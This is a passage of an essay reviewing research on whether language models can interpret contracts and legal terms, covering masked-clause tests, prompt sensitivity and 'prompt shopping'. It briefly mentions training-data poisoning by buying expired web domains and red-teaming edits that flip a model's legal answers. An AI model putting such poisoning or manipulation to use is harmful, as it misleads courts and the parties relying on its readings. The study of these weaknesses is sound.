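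Some of the spread in the *Trident* ratings could also come from the model's tendency to produce certain numbers regardless of the note. When Grimmelmann and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to complete "Rating = __ / 100" with no other context, it gave 50 a probability of about 15% and 0 about 12%, with 10, 90 and 60 next. Asking the same model to rate an unrelated statement in the same format would have shown how much of the spread came from this tendency.

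Arbel and Hoffman designed a more careful test using a 1961 royalty agreement between Duke Ellington and his record company, EMI. The two sides split foreign revenue equally after third parties had taken their fees, but EMI later began using its own affiliates abroad and deducting their fees too. New York's highest court held that "any other affiliate" plainly meant affiliates that existed in 1961. Arbel and Hoffman had GPT-4 write 20 versions of a yes-or-no question about that reading, then asked three models each version ten times. The most common answer was that the term includes later affiliates, though Llama-2's answers gave the court's reading some support.

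Grimmelmann and colleagues object that counting yeses and noes in this way is the same as averaging the models' underlying probabilities and adding "a large dose of random noise". The noise is large for ten answers to a single question, where chance alone gives a standard error of up to 16 percentage points. Over all 200 answers from a model, the standard error is at most 3.5 points, so noise is a small problem here. A more serious objection, which they take from other scholars, is that repeated answers from one model resemble one person answering repeatedly and don't show how much different people would disagree. Jonathan Choi later ran a larger version of this check on wording.

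### A phone call about payment "in the usual manner"

Arbel and Hoffman used *Stewart v. Newbury*, a New York case from 1917, to test whether a model can weigh evidence from outside the contract. A contractor wrote to a company offering to do construction work for a new foundry, either at itemised prices or at cost plus 10%. The two sides then spoke by phone and may have agreed that payment would be "in the usual manner". The company accepted in writing. The contractor billed for the first part of the work, but the company refused to pay until the job was substantially complete. The contractor said that by custom 85% was due at the end of each month, and he stopped work. The court ordered a new trial because of faulty jury instructions and never decided what the parties had meant.

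The researchers gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 the facts in stages. They first told the models to assume that, by default, payment is due only on substantial performance, and asked how the parties would have understood the written deal alone. Then they added the phone call, and after that the evidence of custom. At each stage the models rated their confidence that the duty to pay was monthly. The ratings changed with each addition, and the researchers concluded that the outside evidence mattered to the outcome. They advise readers to look at the direction of the change and ignore the exact figures, because models tend to overstate their confidence.

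They suggest that a judge could use such a test to estimate how much a piece of evidence matters before examining it closely, which would reduce the risk of being swayed unfairly. This would be useful, but the design can't separate the effect of the call from the effect of the custom. "The usual manner" points to monthly payment only if monthly payment was usual, so the call might matter much more after the evidence of custom than before it. Reversing the order would test this. The models also took the call as described, although it was uncertain whether the parties agreed on those words. The method can estimate how much the evidence would matter if true, but a court still has to decide whether to believe it. Adding an irrelevant fact would have been a helpful control, since a model may change its answer simply because the user has added something.

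### The middle path and the recommended checks

These case studies support a proposal about an old dispute in contract law. Textualist courts, typically New York's, stick to the written words to keep litigation cheap and results predictable. Contextualist courts, traditionally California's, admit more evidence of what the parties intended, at the risk of long trials and self-serving testimony. Arbel and Hoffman argue that parties would prefer something in between, with "just enough context to approximate reality". A model can read the whole contract along with emails or other records in seconds, and anyone can run the same query. Arbel and Hoffman think that if courts adopted this method, parties might come to want judges to consider context, and some might agree in the contract itself to be bound by a model's reading.

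Arbel and Hoffman have good reason to want a check on judges' intuitions. They describe an experiment by Lawrence Solan and colleagues in which laypeople and judges answered questions about contract wording and then estimated how many others would agree. Both groups overestimated agreement, and judges did so even when estimating how many other judges would agree with them. A model that disagrees with a court, as in the Ellington case, could at least prompt the judge to reconsider. The claim about cost is less secure. Arbel and Hoffman cite an admittedly limited survey that found no meaningful difference in enforcement costs between textualist and contextualist approaches, so part of the expense the middle path is meant to save may not exist.

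Based on their experiments, they recommend that a judge repeat the question, vary the wording and compare answers from different models. The outputs are evidence for the judge, who still makes the decision. In a review for Jotwell in November 2023, Omri Ben-Shahar, a law professor who had earlier proposed using surveys to interpret contracts, called the article a "proof of concept". He welcomed it but thought it passed too quickly over practical questions, such as whether clever lawyers could manipulate the method.

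### One prenuptial agreement, two answers

Grimmelmann and colleagues think the method fails even with these precautions. They describe a reliability gap, meaning that "small tweaks to the prompt or the system flip the outputs". They also describe an epistemic gap, meaning that nobody has shown that even stable outputs measure what a court wants to know.

Their main example of unreliability is *Famiglio v. Famiglio*. A prenuptial agreement entitled Jennie Famiglio to a payment from her husband Mark that depended on how long they had been married when "a Petition for Dissolution of Marriage is filed". She filed after seven years, dropped the case, and filed again after ten. The payment would be $2.7 million based on the first filing and $4.2 million based on the second. A Florida appeals court chose the first, comparing the clause to a golf course rule about what to do "when a thunderstorm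 approaches", which it read as referring to the first thunderstorm.

Arbel and Hoffman asked which filing counts and looked at the probabilities OpenAI's davinci-003 assigned to the next word. After "The", the model gave "second" a probability of 94.72% and "first" 0.68%. They took this as a guide to the probabilities if the parties were using English in its common sense, though they warn in a footnote against taking the figures literally. By the time Grimmelmann and colleagues tried to repeat the test, OpenAI had withdrawn davinci-003. The replacement OpenAI recommended, a version of GPT-3.5, was more than twice as likely to produce "first" as "second".

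The newer model's answers were also inconsistent. If an answer began "The first" or "The second", the model favoured the first filing by two to one, but if it began "The date of the", the model favoured the second by five to one. A researcher can deal with this by letting the model finish many answers and counting how many favour each date, but the wording of the question can still affect the result. When Grimmelmann and colleagues made the question multiple-choice, GPT-3.5 almost always picked option A, whichever date it contained. Claude 3 models also favoured option A, so agreement between models, one of the recommended checks, can come from a shared bias. GPT-4 models were less affected by the order of the options, but they were affected by the spouses' names. They avoided a firm answer about 80% of the time with Mark and Jennie one way round, and about 50% of the time with the names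 swapped.

Newsom's trampoline question gave a similar result. In 1,000 runs of his two questions on GPT-3.5, "yes" was twice as common as "no". When the first question became "whats landscaping mean?", "no" was six times as common as "yes".

Grimmelmann and colleagues also object that the case studies produce several kinds of numbers that look alike. The last case study is *C & J Fertilizer v. Allied Mutual*, in which a burglar left tyre tracks but none of the "visible marks made by tools" that the policy required. The Iowa Supreme Court held that no policyholder would have expected such a requirement. GPT-4 predicted that most policyholders would expect to need some evidence of forced entry.

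| Case | What the authors recorded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *C & J Fertilizer* | A percentage that GPT-4 wrote in its answer | 90% that policyholders would expect cover for a proven burglary by an outsider |
| *Famiglio* | The probability of the next word in davinci-003 | 94.72% for "second", 0.68% for "first" |
| *Trident* | The average of repeated ratings by three models | About 41 out of 100 that the borrowers' reading is reasonable |
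| *Ellington* | The share of "yes" answers to 20 wordings | Most answers went against the court's reading |

A judge can't compare the 90% with the 94.72%, because the first is a stated percentage and the second is a token probability. Trying several methods makes sense in exploratory work, as Grimmelmann and colleagues acknowledge. But a court would have to choose one method, and that choice could decide the case.

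### What a newer model could fix

The chatbots in these experiments are all long out of date. The *Famiglio* reversal is a disagreement between two of them, so it is weak evidence of how a current model would read the agreement. The preference for option A had already weakened by GPT-4, and newer models may also read long contracts more accurately and be less easily distracted by names. Sensitivity to wording may be harder to remove because, as Grimmelmann and colleagues argue, companies train chatbots to pick up cues about what each user wants.

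Other objections apply to any model. The probability of the next word depends on the words before it, and repeated answers from one model are not a sample of people. Someone also has to choose the question and the scoring method. A court can't rerun a test on a model that its developer has shut down, which matters because contracts can last many years. The *Trident* loan was to run for 15 years, and another contract in the article was more than 50 years old when it reached New York's highest court. Models that anyone can download, such as Llama-2 or the ten used for the flood exclusion, can largely avoid this problem if someone keeps a copy.

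A better model wouldn't close the epistemic gap either, though it might make the gap easier to close. Arbel and Hoffman describe the Katrina chart as a conclusion "based on a statistical analysis of billions of texts". Grimmelmann and colleagues reply that exposure to text proves nothing by itself, since playing the entire training data aloud to a tortoise would not make it a better authority on English. The comparison is unfair to systems that plainly use English well, but it correctly implies that their authority has to be shown by testing. Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams compared GPT-3.5 Turbo with a survey of 2,800 English speakers about the meaning of statutory terms, and three of their four ways of asking the model gave significantly different results from the survey.

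Researchers can repeat that comparison for each new model, and it suits insurance policies that the public buys. It is less useful for *Trident*, where lawyers negotiated a $56 million loan, so a survey of the public would not be relevant. Court rulings cannot replace the survey if the purpose is to catch courts' mistakes. It is also unclear whether such disputes have a correct answer.

### When a plausible reason is wrong

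Without an outside test, people tend to judge a model's answer by how convincing it sounds. Grimmelmann and colleagues call the result "Potemkin interpretation", an attractive facade with nothing behind it. People trust a judge's opinion partly because judges have had to work through the law to write a persuasive one, but a model can write one without doing that work. They most clearly criticize the appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky, who had Claude decide 37 Supreme Court cases from the briefs. Claude matched the court in 27, and in the other ten Unikowsky often found Claude more persuasive.

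Arbel and Hoffman are more careful. They call GPT-4's answers about the burglary policy "facially plausible" and tell readers to demand proof. But they seem to have accepted a plausible reason too quickly when they discuss *Haines v. City of New York*. In 1924 the city agreed to build a sewage plant for upstate communities to protect its own water supply. By the 1970s the plant was near capacity, and a developer argued that the city had to expand it. The contract set no end date and did not say who would pay for more capacity, so the court had to fill the gaps. It held that the city had to keep the plant running as long as it needed the water, but did not have to enlarge it.

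Arbel and Hoffman gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 the contract and asked them to assess possible arguments. Neither model concluded that the city could end the arrangement whenever it liked, which broadly fits the court's ruling. On whether the city had to expand the plant, GPT-4's answer strongly contradicted the court's and relied on Section 6, which requires the city to extend the sewer lines when future growth makes this necessary. Arbel and Hoffman say the court neglected that section. Yet in the passage they quote from the opinion, the court addresses this requirement, saying that the city must extend "the lines of that facility to meet future increased demand" and explaining why this does not require a bigger plant.

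## Predicting a clause that has been removed from a contract

GPT-4 and the court disagreed about the *Haines* sewage contract, and there is no independent way to check which was right. Grimmelmann and colleagues argue more generally that no experiment can show that a model's legal readings are correct, because there is "no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning". If there were one, courts wouldn't need to interpret anything. Researchers can only measure how closely a model matches something else, such as dictionaries, surveys or judges' opinions.

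None of these establishes what two particular parties agreed to. Survey respondents are other people answering at another time, and a court's ruling binds the parties whether or not it matches what they meant. In their earlier article, Arbel and Hoffman sought only a best guess about what the parties would have said. Grimmelmann and colleagues call this circular if the best guess is defined as whatever the model guesses.

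Hoffman says in *Contract MadLibs* that the objection stumped him and Arbel at first. They eventually answered it by creating contract questions with known answers. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), they took real contracts and removed, or "masked", a term that the parties had negotiated. They described an event that would trigger the term, gave readers the rest of the contract, and asked what the parties had agreed. Wilson Taylor used the same idea in 1953 to measure how readable a passage was. He deleted words and counted how many of them readers could restore.

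### A truckload of tea bottles

Arbel and Hoffman began with three contracts: a talent agency's agreement with a touring rapper, a law firm's fee agreement with an injured worker, and a supply contract between a bottle maker, CKS, and Milo's Tea Company. All three came from a paywalled database of federal court filings, so the models were less likely to have seen them in training. The researchers wrote the disputes themselves.

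In the bottles dispute, Milo's has promised to buy all the plastic containers it needs from CKS. It tells CKS that it expects to need about 110,000 extra bottles for a marketing campaign. CKS makes the bottles and stores them for several months, but Milo's then refuses to take them. Can CKS make Milo's pay? Readers chose among four answers:

- no, because the parties did not agree to use forecasts for planning inventory
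- no, because Milo's has to pay only for signed purchase orders
- yes, because CKS relied on a projection from Milo's
- yes, because CKS has held the bottles for a long time

The masked clause dealt with stock that CKS held "as a result of a purchase order or forecast". CKS could deliver the stock and bill for it if it became obsolete, if CKS had held it for more than three months, or if CKS still had it when the contract ended. Arbel and Hoffman marked the answer about the projection as correct.

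A reader who chose the answer about storage could fairly complain, because the clause requires more than a forecast, and the further condition that best fits these facts is storage for more than three months. Arbel and Hoffman admit that this answer is tempting, but prefer their own because the forecast led CKS to make the bottles. They chose a multiple-choice format to avoid arguments about how to grade written answers. Nobody disputes what the masked words are, but someone still had to interpret them to write the answer key.

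### How people and models scored

The human readers were 465 members of the public, 77 law students, and 48 lawyers and judges with a median of 18.5 years in practice. Guessing would give a score of 25%. Lay readers averaged 55% across the three disputes and lawyers 59%, with law students in between. The differences were not statistically significant.

Arbel and Hoffman gave the same task to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2, Qwen 3.6 and GLM 5.1. They ran each model 20 times, without internet access or other tools, and shuffled the order of the answers. The models averaged 88%, ranging from 70% for GLM 5.1 to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6.

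The models' lead over lay readers varies widely by dispute. On the rapper's contract, the leading models scored above 90% and lay readers only 32%. On the bottles, 84 of the 120 model runs (70%) were right, which Arbel and Hoffman treat as roughly level with the lay readers' 62%. The lawyers scored 37.5%. Most of those who got it wrong chose the answer about signed purchase orders, a sensible arrangement that may well be usual in the industry. Some of the models' lead may also arise because models don't tire, while lay readers may have lost patience with a long supply contract in an online survey that paid about $12 an hour.

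A follow-up question asked what price CKS could charge. The masked clause allowed it to bill at "then-current prices" or at raw-material prices plus storage. Of the 84 runs that got the main question right, none chose this answer and 81 chose the contract price listed in Section 1. Arbel and Hoffman suspect that the prominent price list misled the models. In their answer key, "then-current prices" means market prices, though the phrase could also mean the contract price at the time of billing. Across the three disputes, about 26% of people and 54% of model runs got both questions right, compared with roughly 6% expected from guessing.

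### Taking the contract away

A model could score well just by knowing how such deals usually work. To test this, Arbel and Hoffman gave the models only the contract's title and the dispute, told them the contract was missing because of a user's error, and asked them to answer as best they could. Accuracy fell from 88% to 68%.

They estimate that about two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about deals, and the rest from the language of the particular contract. The scores are consistent with this, since guessing gives 25%, giving the models the title and the dispute adds 43 points, and giving them the full contract adds another 20. General expectations therefore account for 43 of the 63 points above chance.

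For the bottles and the law firm's fee, the models did at least as well without the contract as with it, but for the rapper's contract they fell almost to chance without it. With only three disputes, "two thirds" roughly means that expectations were enough in two of them and nearly useless in the third.

The rapper's contract is also the one whose remaining text came closest to revealing the answer. The masked term entitled the agency to its commission even if the show did not take place, unless the agency's gross negligence was to blame. The readers had to decide whether the agency could collect after the artist slipped, fell and cancelled. The researchers left in Section 6, which says "A cancellation does not affect the right of Agency to Commission." Arbel and Hoffman point out that Section 6 doesn't give the amount owed or mention gross negligence. Still, finding this sentence takes careful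 reading, which is useful but easier than inferring an unwritten term from the rest of a bargain, and a contract with a real gap may contain no such sentence.

In another check, Arbel and Hoffman used a model to help redraft each contract to favour the other side, but kept the questions and answers the same. Accuracy fell to 60%. Hoffman explains that the models changed their predictions to incorrect ones, which implies that accuracy still meant agreement with the original clause. If so, the models responded to the text, but about 60% of their answers still matched the original clause after the redraft. Arbel and Hoffman call the models "excessively obstinate" in this test.

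They also considered whether the models were picking up clues from the multiple-choice answers. They collected 145 newly filed agreements from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) database, masked one clause in each, and asked yes-or-no questions about who should win a neutrally described dispute. They paid particular attention to hard disputes. A dispute counted as hard for one model if two other models mostly got it wrong without seeing the contract.

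| Test | Score from guessing | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three original disputes | 25% | 68% | 88% |
| A development set of 60 agreements | 50% | 76% | 82% |
| Hard disputes among the 145 agreements | 50% | 26% | 49% |

In the last row, having the contract nearly doubled the models' accuracy, which supports the claim that they use it. But their accuracy was still only 49%, no better than chance on a yes-or-no question. Arbel and Hoffman call this analysis exploratory because they devised it after seeing the data. They had also tried to identify the hard disputes in advance, but found no reliable gain from the contract that way. A court would have the same difficulty, because it couldn't look up the missing clause to learn whether its case was hard.

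### The licensee with an unusual right

To cover more kinds of deal, Arbel and Hoffman masked one clause in each of 119 commercial contracts from SEC filings, nearly all from 2025 and 2026. A seventh model wrote multiple-choice questions about the missing clauses, and the six models tested averaged 87%, with scores from 84% to 92%. GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, whose training ended in August 2025, did as well on contracts filed after that date as on the whole set, so they had not simply memorised the documents.

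The models did best on documents that follow a template, scoring 98% on promissory notes and 95% on credit facilities. They scored 76% on employment agreements and 61% on indemnification provisions, in which one party agrees to cover the other's losses. Structure seems to matter outside law too. *What am I missing here?* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash on replacing a missing sentence in stories, recipes and Wikipedia articles, and found that they did poorly when the text was loosely structured. Those models are older, and they had to write the sentence themselves, which is harder than recognising it among four options.

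Arbel and Hoffman then had a model sort the 119 masked clauses by whether they followed the usual market term or legal default. The six models were right 93.6% of the time on standard clauses and 59.8% on unusual ones. Together with the overall score, these percentages imply that only 22 of the clauses were unusual. Arbel and Hoffman call the results suggestive, because experts might sort some clauses differently.

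The 59.8% is impressive because a model that only recited standard terms would have got almost all of the unusual clauses wrong. The models must have used other information, most likely the rest of the contract. But the result is much less reassuring for a party who bargained for an unusual term. One licence in the set allowed the licensee to sublicense its rights to anyone without the licensor's consent, and all six models got that clause wrong. Suppose a company had negotiated this right, perhaps by paying a higher royalty, and the clause was then accidentally left out of the signed copy. If the court consulted the models, all six predictions would go against the company, and it might lose the right it had negotiated.

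The 87% average is therefore misleading for anyone in that position. The errors mostly affect parties who departed from the standard deal, and those parties have the most to lose if a court fills the gap with a standard term. An unusual term doesn't always protect the weaker side, but where one side writes the standard forms, the usual terms are likely to suit it. Arbel and Hoffman concede that in consumer contracts their method may produce answers that benefit firms. They argue that surveys aren't obviously better, because they are expensive and consumers tend to expect the terms firms have already accustomed them to.

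They also say that 60% still beats every group of people they tested. That comparison doesn't work because the people answered questions about only the three original disputes, so nobody knows how lawyers would have done on the 22 unusual clauses. The bottles dispute suggests that lawyers favor standard terms too, but that is one case. Arbel and Hoffman also cite the 60% from the redrafted contracts to support their estimate of accuracy on unusual deals. If that score measured agreement with the original clause, it shows how often the models kept their old answer, not how often they would recover an unusual term.

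Arbel and Hoffman would not use the method for one-off deals with good reason to be unusual, unless the contract names a model to interpret it. This limit is sensible, but it helps only if the court can tell that the deal is unusual, and the licence might look ordinary except for the missing clause.

### When all six models agree

Consulting several models helps less with this problem than one might hope, because they tend to miss the same contracts. Across the 119 contracts, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.54, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the models miss exactly the same contracts. All six models missed the same five contracts. If each had independently missed one contract in eight, the chance of all six missing a given contract would be about four in a million. In an exploratory review, a model classed the removed clauses in all five contracts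 as reversing a market or legal default.

On two of those five contracts, all six models gave the same wrong answer. All six were right on 87 contracts, so a unanimous answer was right 87 times out of 89, but both exceptions involved unusual terms. Arbel and Hoffman conclude that a panel of models makes it possible to repeat and challenge a result, but does not provide independent verification.

Grimmelmann and colleagues had warned that models can converge on arbitrary answers, as when several favoured option A in the *Famiglio* test. Here the models converged because they had learned what contracts usually say. That is a better reason, but it makes the error harder to catch, because a judge has little reason to question a commercially sensible answer that every model gives.

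### A missing clause and a disputed word

Masking answers part of the objection. If the question is what the parties wrote, there is a ground truth, and an experiment can measure how often a model recovers it. But many disputes are about the meaning of words that are already in the contract, as *Snell* was about "landscaping". A model's success at restoring a missing inventory clause is weak evidence that it would read that word correctly. A closer test would be to take policies that define "landscaping", hide the definition, and ask the model whether various jobs fall within it. Even that would show only whether the model can predict an insurer's definition, and Snell's insurer hadn't written one.

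A term that researchers have hidden also differs from one that never existed. Hoffman accepts that a written term may leave traces in the rest of the document. He and Arbel say that their task best matches cases where the parties agreed on a term but failed to write it down, or would readily have agreed if they had thought about it. It provides little evidence about parties who disagreed or left the point open on purpose. They guess that most live disputes are of the kinds their task fits, but note that parties tend to settle cases with predictable outcomes, so the gaps that reach a court may be harder to fill.

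A model can also predict a term correctly without settling whether the term is fair. In the fee dispute, the injured worker has been out of work for three months. The day after he hires the law firm, his employer offers him $60,000, and he accepts without telling his lawyers. The masked clause made him liable for the full contingency fee if he settled without their knowledge or consent. At the agreement's rate of 33.3%, the fee is about $20,000. The top models got this question right every time. The worker could admit that the agreement said this and still argue that no court should make him pay $20,000 to lawyers he had hired the day before.

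## What happens when the same question is reworded

Arbel and Hoffman shuffled the order of the answers in their gap-filling tests, which guards against some models' tendency to choose option A. A model's answer can also change when the question is reworded without changing its content, which researchers call prompt sensitivity. A model that says a policy covers a loss should not then say that the policy fails to cover it. Researchers have tested models for this consistency on sets of between two and 138 disputes.

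### From two disputes to a hundred

Waldon and colleagues red-teamed Newsom's two cases, meaning they deliberately looked for weaknesses. They edited his questions about "landscaping" and "physically restrained" to get the opposite answers. Extremely subtle edits were enough, and they think a judge could make such edits unintentionally. They call this danger "prejudiced prompting". Because they searched for wordings that worked, their results show that a small edit can reverse an answer, but not how often an unintentional edit would.

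Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) tests how much a model's answer depends on the wording of the question. Choi took five contract disputes from Arbel and Hoffman's first article, where they had tried 20 wordings, and had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each. For every paraphrase, he compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two possible answers. Purushothama and colleagues describe the answers as considerably sensitive to wording across various models, training methods and ways of processing the output. They also note, as a weakness in the design, that Claude reworded the whole scenario, including the disputed term, and made some substantial changes. In a dispute about "any other affiliate", for example, a paraphrase that uses "any related company" may deserve a different answer.

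Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges*, an account of a panel discussion, describes Carissa Chen's research on whether a language model could pass as the "ordinary reader" whom textualists have in mind. Chen, who is studying for a doctorate in economics and a law degree, ran more than 800,000 queries, putting 100 questions about the meaning of legal texts to 16 commercial models from the ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude families. She concluded that none of them could pass. Irrelevant remarks affected the answers. For example, telling a model that "Red is the best color in the world" influenced its answer on whether a tomato is a vegetable. Chen also warned that the same commercial model might answer the same question differently a few months later, whereas a person probably wouldn't.

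The account includes no figure for how often the remark about red changed an answer, and no comparison with people who heard the same remark. People's views on tomatoes may also shift. The finding still matters for courts because descriptions of real disputes are full of details that have no bearing on what a word means. GPT-4 had a similar problem in the *Famiglio* test, where the spouses' names affected its answers.

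Chen also worried about training data, citing work by Google researchers suggesting that someone could plant a false fact in it for as little as $60 by buying expired web domains. Newsom had thought it "almost inconceivable" that anyone could bias a model's reading this way unnoticed. The $60 figure weakens his argument but doesn't refute it, because planting a fact may be much easier than shifting the meaning of a common word, which appears in millions of other places.

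### Nine ways to ask about Belinda's paint

Purushothama and colleagues used the largest set of disputes, the 138 insurance scenarios that include Belinda's cracked bathtub. They left the policy and the facts alone and changed only the question at the end, using the same nine forms for every scenario. Each question began by asking how ordinary speakers of English would understand the disputed term, which in Belinda's case was "internal source". The rest of the question took one of these forms:

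| Form | Question, applied to Belinda | Answer that means "covered" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Is Belinda covered, yes or no? | Yes |
| No/yes | Is Belinda covered, no or yes? | Yes |
| Negation | Is Belinda not covered, yes or no? | No |
| Agreement | Do you agree that "Belinda is covered"? | Yes |
| Agreement with negation | Do you agree that "Belinda is not covered"? | No |
| Disagreement | Do you disagree that "Belinda is covered"? | No |
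| Disagreement with negation | Do you disagree that "Belinda is not covered"? | Yes |
| Options | A. Belinda is covered. B. Belinda is not covered. | A |
| Options flipped | A. Belinda is not covered. B. Belinda is covered. | B |

The 15 models and 138 scenarios made 2,070 model-scenario pairs. In nine of these pairs, the model reached the same verdict under all nine forms of the question. In the other 2,061, the model found the loss covered under some forms and not covered under others.

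The models gave the same answer to all nine forms of a question about as often as coin flips would. Nine flips all match one time in 256, or about eight times in 2,070. But not all the models were guessing. GPT-4 was unanimous on only 5 of the 138 scenarios, but at least seven of its nine answers agreed on 125 of them, compared with about 25 for coin flips. It usually favored one answer and gave a different one on one or two of the forms.

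Several of the other models gave answers that hardly depended on the scenario. In the plain yes/no form, two versions of Llama with 1 billion parameters answered "covered" to all 138 scenarios, and an instruction-tuned version with 8 billion answered "not covered" to all 138. The researchers compare such models to stopped clocks. A model that says "yes" to everything and always picks the same letter would split its answers five to four on every scenario, because "yes" means "covered" in four of the seven yes-or-no forms and "not covered" in the other three. The smallest instruction-tuned Llama split five to four on 129 of the 138.

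Models were least consistent when asked whether they disagreed that the policyholder was covered. Their answers to this form went against their own majority verdict in about 61% of pairs, compared with 9% for the plain yes/no question. Even for a large model, the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama, the share of scenarios judged to be covered changed by 46 percentage points when the statement it was asked about changed from "is covered" to "is not covered".

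### How well the answers matched people's

A stable answer can still be wrong, so the researchers also compared the models with people who had judged the same scenarios. For each form of the question, they fitted a separate line between model probabilities and human answers and measured the fit with the R-squared statistic.

R-squared compares the line's errors with the errors from predicting the same average figure for every scenario. If the squared errors add up to 100 using the average and 40 using the line, R-squared is 0.60. A value of 1 means the line predicts every scenario perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than the average. GPT-4, asked the plain yes/no question, had the best result at 0.60, followed by the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama at 0.52. No other model got above 0.5 with any form of the question.

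For one form of the question, Llama leaned further towards "not covered" as more people answered "covered". A model that overlooks a "not" would produce this pattern, since it would be answering the opposite question.

They also ran a simpler test of whether a model's probabilities could predict which answer most people gave. They found the point on the model's scale where its line predicted an even split, and counted everything above that point as a prediction of "covered". GPT-4 could favour "not covered" by up to 0.25 and still count as predicting "covered". Scored this way, it matched the human majority on 83% of the 138 scenarios. Always predicting "covered" would have matched the majority on 61%, because most people thought the policy covered the loss in 84 scenarios.

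The 83% figure is generous because the researchers used the human answers to set the cut-off and reported the best of the nine forms. A judge who asks a model about a new dispute has no survey to calibrate against. Purushothama and colleagues argue that a tool that errs one time in six defeats its purpose. Whether such a tool is useful depends partly on how well judges would do without it. Nobody gave judges these 138 scenarios, but the judges in Solan's experiment overestimated how many people agreed with them, so their unaided guesses would not be perfect either.

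### Prompt shopping

A litigant who knows that answers vary can keep rewording the question until the model gives a favourable answer, then show the court only that answer. Critics call this prompt shopping. The researchers used only nine forms of the question, none designed to favour a party, yet GPT-4 gave each side at least one favourable verdict in 133 of the 138 disputes.

A lawyer who tries more wordings is more likely to get the answer they want. If each wording has a 10% chance of producing that answer, independently of the others, the lawyer has an 88% chance of getting it at least once in 20 tries. A judge would be suspicious of a brief that relied on asking the model whether it disagreed that Belinda was not covered, so in practice the lawyer would look for a wording that reads naturally. Waldon and colleagues' subtle edits suggest that such wordings exist.

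Lawyers can choose which facts to give a model, as well as how to phrase the question, to get the answer they want. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen (2025) point out that models appeal to judges because they respond to context, which is also why small changes in the prompt alter the answers. Someone has to choose the context, and they compare that choice to *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), in which the Supreme Court relied on the major questions doctrine to strike down a plan to forgive student loans. Under that doctrine, Congress must explicitly authorize an agency to decide something of great political importance. Justice Barrett defended the doctrine as common sense about how a reasonable reader takes context into account. Pruss and Allen find it unclear how she separates such context from a value brought in from outside the statute.

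A judge writing a prompt about the loan plan would meet the same difficulty. A prompt that mentions how much money was at stake invites a narrower reading of the agency's power than one that leaves it out, yet both could quote the statute accurately. The judge also has to decide whether to supply the legal rule or its purpose, and either may properly change the answer.

Prompt shopping poses a further risk for the protective canons because it could make a term appear ambiguous. A policyholder might want a court to find a term ambiguous and apply *contra proferentem*. Her lawyer could ask a chatbot two versions of the same question, get a yes and a no, and offer the answers as proof that readers could differ. But the answers may conflict because the model has trouble with the word "not", in which case they aren't evidence that the policy is ambiguous. An insurer could likewise find three wordings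 that all produce "clearly not covered" and present the term as plain.

The simplest explanation for the smallest Llama's nearly even splits on 129 policies is that it says "yes" whatever the policy contains, but the splits could be mistaken for evidence that the policies are ambiguous. Researchers could check whether variation in a model's answers is ever informative by comparing the scenarios where its answers vary most with those where people disagree most. If the two sets largely matched, variation would at least be a reason to look harder at the text.

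### Confusing questions and small models

Not all of the inconsistency should be blamed on the models. Some of the nine questions are hard for people too, as Purushothama and colleagues say of the one that combines "disagree" with "not". Many English speakers would also answer the plain negation, "Is Belinda not covered?", with "No", meaning that she isn't, but the scoring counts "no" as "covered". The researchers did not ask people all nine questions, so nobody knows how consistent a person would have been.

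Four forms accounted for 67% of the verdicts that went against a model's majority: the two with "disagree", the one asking for agreement that the policyholder is not covered, and the first of the multiple-choice versions. On the remaining five forms, the models were unanimous only 33% of the time. That is better than the 6% expected from coin flips, but the verdict still depended on the form two thirds of the time. One of the five is the ambiguous "Is Belinda not covered?", so the rate for clear questions is probably somewhat higher.

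The choice of models is a bigger reason for caution. Of the 15, only GPT-4 had much training beyond the instruction stage. Several had only pretraining, including a version of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. The 14 models other than GPT-4 produced 1,928 of the 2,061 inconsistent pairs.

The researchers chose models with only pretraining because these directly test Newsom's argument from training data. The poor results are strong evidence against the idea that a huge quantity of text is enough, but much weaker evidence against the chatbots a judge would use today, which have had a great deal of further training.

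GPT-4's figure of 133 inconsistent scenarios is more relevant for judges, though GPT-4 is old too. All 138 scenarios come from one field, insurance, and they have been public since 2023, so some models may have seen them in training.

### Newer models

A follow-up by Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider, *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), tested GPT-5 on similar scenarios with a new set of human answers and fewer forms of question. They ran it with and without "reasoning", the stage in which a model writes out its working before it answers. According to Purushothama and colleagues, GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively robust to changes in the prompt but still did not match human judgments well.

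If that result holds up, newer models may be largely unaffected by rewording but still fail to match the judgments of ordinary readers. Reasoning could plausibly make their answers more consistent, since a model that first works out what "disagree" and "not" mean together is less likely to misread them. But working through a question's grammar gives a model no new information about what ordinary readers think. Careful reasoning could even move its answers further from theirs, if most people answer on a quick impression.

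Greater stability also makes the remaining errors harder to notice, because a judge who rewords the question gets the same wrong answer each time. When GPT-4's answer about Belinda's paint changes with the wording, a careful judge has reason to doubt it.

Reasoning doesn't guarantee stability in other legal tasks. Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme gave commercial models with a reasoning stage a summary of a case and asked which party should win. The same model could give different answers to an identical prompt. This doesn't contradict the GPT-5 result, because deciding a whole case involves much more than reading one term, but a judge can't assume a model is stable just because it is described as a reasoning model.

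Leading models also differ in how much rewording affects them. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* took questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks for testing models, and rewrote the facts as a layperson might describe them, first calmly and then in distress. The effect on the three frontier models tested ranged from almost none to marked. The study tested how people describe their legal problems rather than disputed words in contracts, but it suggests that a court would have to check the particular model it meant to use, and repeat the check whenever the developer replaced that model.

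### A taco, a sandwich and a poll of one

Arbel and Hoffman think critics have exaggerated the problem. In their gap-filling experiments, the results converged across model families, settings and prompt variations, and the models disagreed with one another much less than people did. They also cite a study that asked people and models deliberately divisive questions about ordinary meaning, such as whether a taco is a sandwich. A typical person's answer was 21 to 23 points from the whole group's average. GPT-4.1 was 19.7 points away and Claude Opus 4.1 was 22.9.

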